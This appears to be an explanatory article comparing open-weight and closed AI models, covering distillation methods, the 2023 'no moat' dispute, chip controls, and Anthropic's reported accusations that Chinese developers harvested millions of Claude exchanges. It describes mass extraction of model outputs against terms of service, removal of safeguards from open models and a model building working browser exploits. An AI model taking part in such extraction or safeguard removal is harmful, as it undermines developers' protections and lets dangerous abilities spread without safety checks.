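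Averages also hide large gaps on particular tasks. In Mozilla's figures, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on professional office work, which means graders should prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41%.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so the real gap may be wider than the measured one.

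### What runs on a single graphics processor

Some models that anyone can download are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about 44 of them.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Mozilla's more recent comparison uses a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best model that runs on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model, and the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below. These gaps are in points, not time, so they don't show whether small models still catch up within a year.

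Small models of this kind are usually over-trained, in the sense of past compute-optimal, so that they can run on cheap hardware.

### How distillation works

In the simplest form, a developer writes or collects a set of questions and has the stronger model, called the teacher, answer them. It then removes bad answers, for instance by running the code they contain or checking a maths result against a known solution, and fine-tunes the weaker model, called the student, on the remaining questions and answers. The student learns by predicting the next token of the teacher's answer, as in pretraining.

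Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described such a project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had pretrained on 18 trillion tokens.

A developer that can run the teacher itself can use a richer form, because it can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student then minimises

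−Σ p_T(v) × ln p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured herself a cup of" and continues with "tea". From ordinary text, the student learns only that "tea" came next. From the teacher, it might learn that "tea" had a probability of 45%, "coffee" 40% and "gravel" almost none. Each token therefore carries more information.

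### The "no moat" dispute of 2023

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model. Collecting the answers cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won about as often as the OpenAI model's.

Two months later, a memo by a Google researcher leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The researcher argued that volunteers could now improve small models for about $100 at a time and build on each other's work, while Google spent months on each giant model. The researcher also predicted that customers would not pay for a closed model if a free one was about as good.

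Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues replied that same month in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, but their facts were often wrong. Adding imitation data helped much less than starting from a stronger base model.

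Alpaca's low price was misleading for the same reason. Its fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours, but Meta had spent more than 80,000 on pretraining LLaMA.

Both sides were partly right. As the memo predicted, open-weight models became good enough to compete for many uses. But the ones that came close to the frontier were built on new, expensive base models, and closed models have stayed some months ahead ever since.

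### Learning from worked solutions

Distillation became much more effective once teacher models wrote out their reasoning. According to its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, most of them worked solutions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, it solved only 47.0%, so a model of this size gained more from copying a stronger model's solutions than from finding its own.

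Fine-tuning on even a small number of solutions can help. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 solutions generated by a Google model. The Qwen model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because it was also made to reason for longer. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens would cost about $8 million by the formula used earlier for DeepSeek's models.

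These results are compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' findings. A worked solution contains the steps as well as the answer, and most of those steps probably appeared in the 18 trillion tokens the base model was trained on. Fine-tuning seems to teach the model when to use them and how to check its work, but a thousand maths solutions can't supply facts the base model never learned.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured the limits of the richer form of distillation, in which the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. In experiments with teachers and students of up to 12.6 billion parameters, a student's loss depended on its size, the number of training tokens and the quality of its teacher. With enough data or compute, distillation did not reach a lower loss than ordinary training. The teacher helps the student learn faster, but the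 student's size still limits how much it can learn. A better teacher could produce a worse student if the gap between them was too large.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. The full total is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The middle term is the compute the teacher uses to process the student's text. Take a student with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and a teacher with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Training the teacher takes 97% of the total. Busbridge and colleagues therefore found that ordinary training is usually better if a developer must first train a teacher for a single student, and that distillation is better, up to a point, if the teacher already exists.

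A newcomer that trains on the outputs of somebody else's finished model avoids the cost of training that model. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 800,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000, or a hundredth of Arcee's budget for Trinity Large. The main obstacle is permission, because the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this use.

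### Collecting answers on a mass scale

Chinese developers have widely distilled American models, and some have said so in print. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, 17 November 2026). In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, though they don't call for copying American models.

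Anthropic describes something much larger and more secretive. In February 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on over 16 million exchanges with Claude, where an exchange is one request and its reply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives these later counts:

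| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000. Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the number of outputs DeepSeek used to distil R1, so even if only a small share were useful, that would be enough to train a strong student model.

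Most of the data collection that Anthropic describes targeted Claude's written-out reasoning in coding and agentic tasks, where the model uses software tools over many steps. Some developers also used Claude to grade answers, clean training data and write exercises for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the replies as their own. If so, a test that used those companies' own services could have measured Claude by mistake. AISI avoided this problem by running the open-weight models through other providers.

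According to Anthropic's research, distillation can transfer dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. The safeguards that stop Claude from assisting attackers don't transfer with those abilities.

These attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, but they have some official support. Exame reports that the FBI and two other American agencies issued a warning two days earlier, naming six Chinese companies that they said had systematically collected the outputs of American models since 2024. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who called an earlier accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Tian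 used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic's September account also accuses.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

It is hard to tell how much of GLM-5.3's improvement came from distillation, which means training on another model's answers. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Anthropic says that Z.ai collected answers to cyber challenges from a leading American model shortly before the release. If both accounts are true, distillation probably contributed to the improvement, but Z.ai's own reinforcement learning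 may have contributed more.

### Do chip controls still matter?

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. The controls are meant to make frontier training slower and more expensive for Chinese developers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argued that distillation undermines the controls, because a developer can copy capabilities it lacks the chips to develop.

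According to Liu, Anthropic also argued that the controls still work because large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing. The American company's chips generate the teacher's answers, and fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of those answers would take about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or fewer than 1,000 chip-hours. Pretraining the same model on 18 trillion tokens takes 4,500 times as much compute. The controls therefore do little to stop the fine-tuning, but they make it harder to build a strong base model, run large-scale reinforcement learning and serve many customers.

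Smuggling weakens the controls somewhat. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which is only about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

### Is cost a lasting barrier?

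The argument that developers with smaller budgets will stay behind rests partly on the leaders' rising spending, including on reinforcement learning, which somebody has to pay for before there are worked solutions to copy. A student model can learn what its teacher model can already do, but it has to learn anything beyond that without the teacher. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

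Leading developers can also make their models harder to distil. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. It now summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, which makes the text less useful for training. If leaders keep their best models private for longer, followers will have only weaker models to distil, and could fall further behind even if training costs stay the same.

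Whether to release a model openly is also a business decision. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a paid service, according to Epoch AI's table, and Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. If developers like these stopped releasing their best models openly, users without the money to train their own would fall further behind the frontier.

But developers can't take back an open-weight model once they have released it. AISI points out that people can keep and share copies indefinitely, and remove the model's safeguards. The best freely available model therefore can't get worse, however much the next frontier model costs to train.

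Open-weight models are also often much cheaper to use. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28, at list prices. But running a model yourself takes equipment and skill. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a major difficulty with open models, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

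How much the remaining lag matters depends on what a model is used for. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* says he has access to a leading closed model but sometimes prefers a 27-billion-parameter model for programming, because working with it in small steps helps him understand the code.

A six-month lag gives cyber defenders little time to prepare, and a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.
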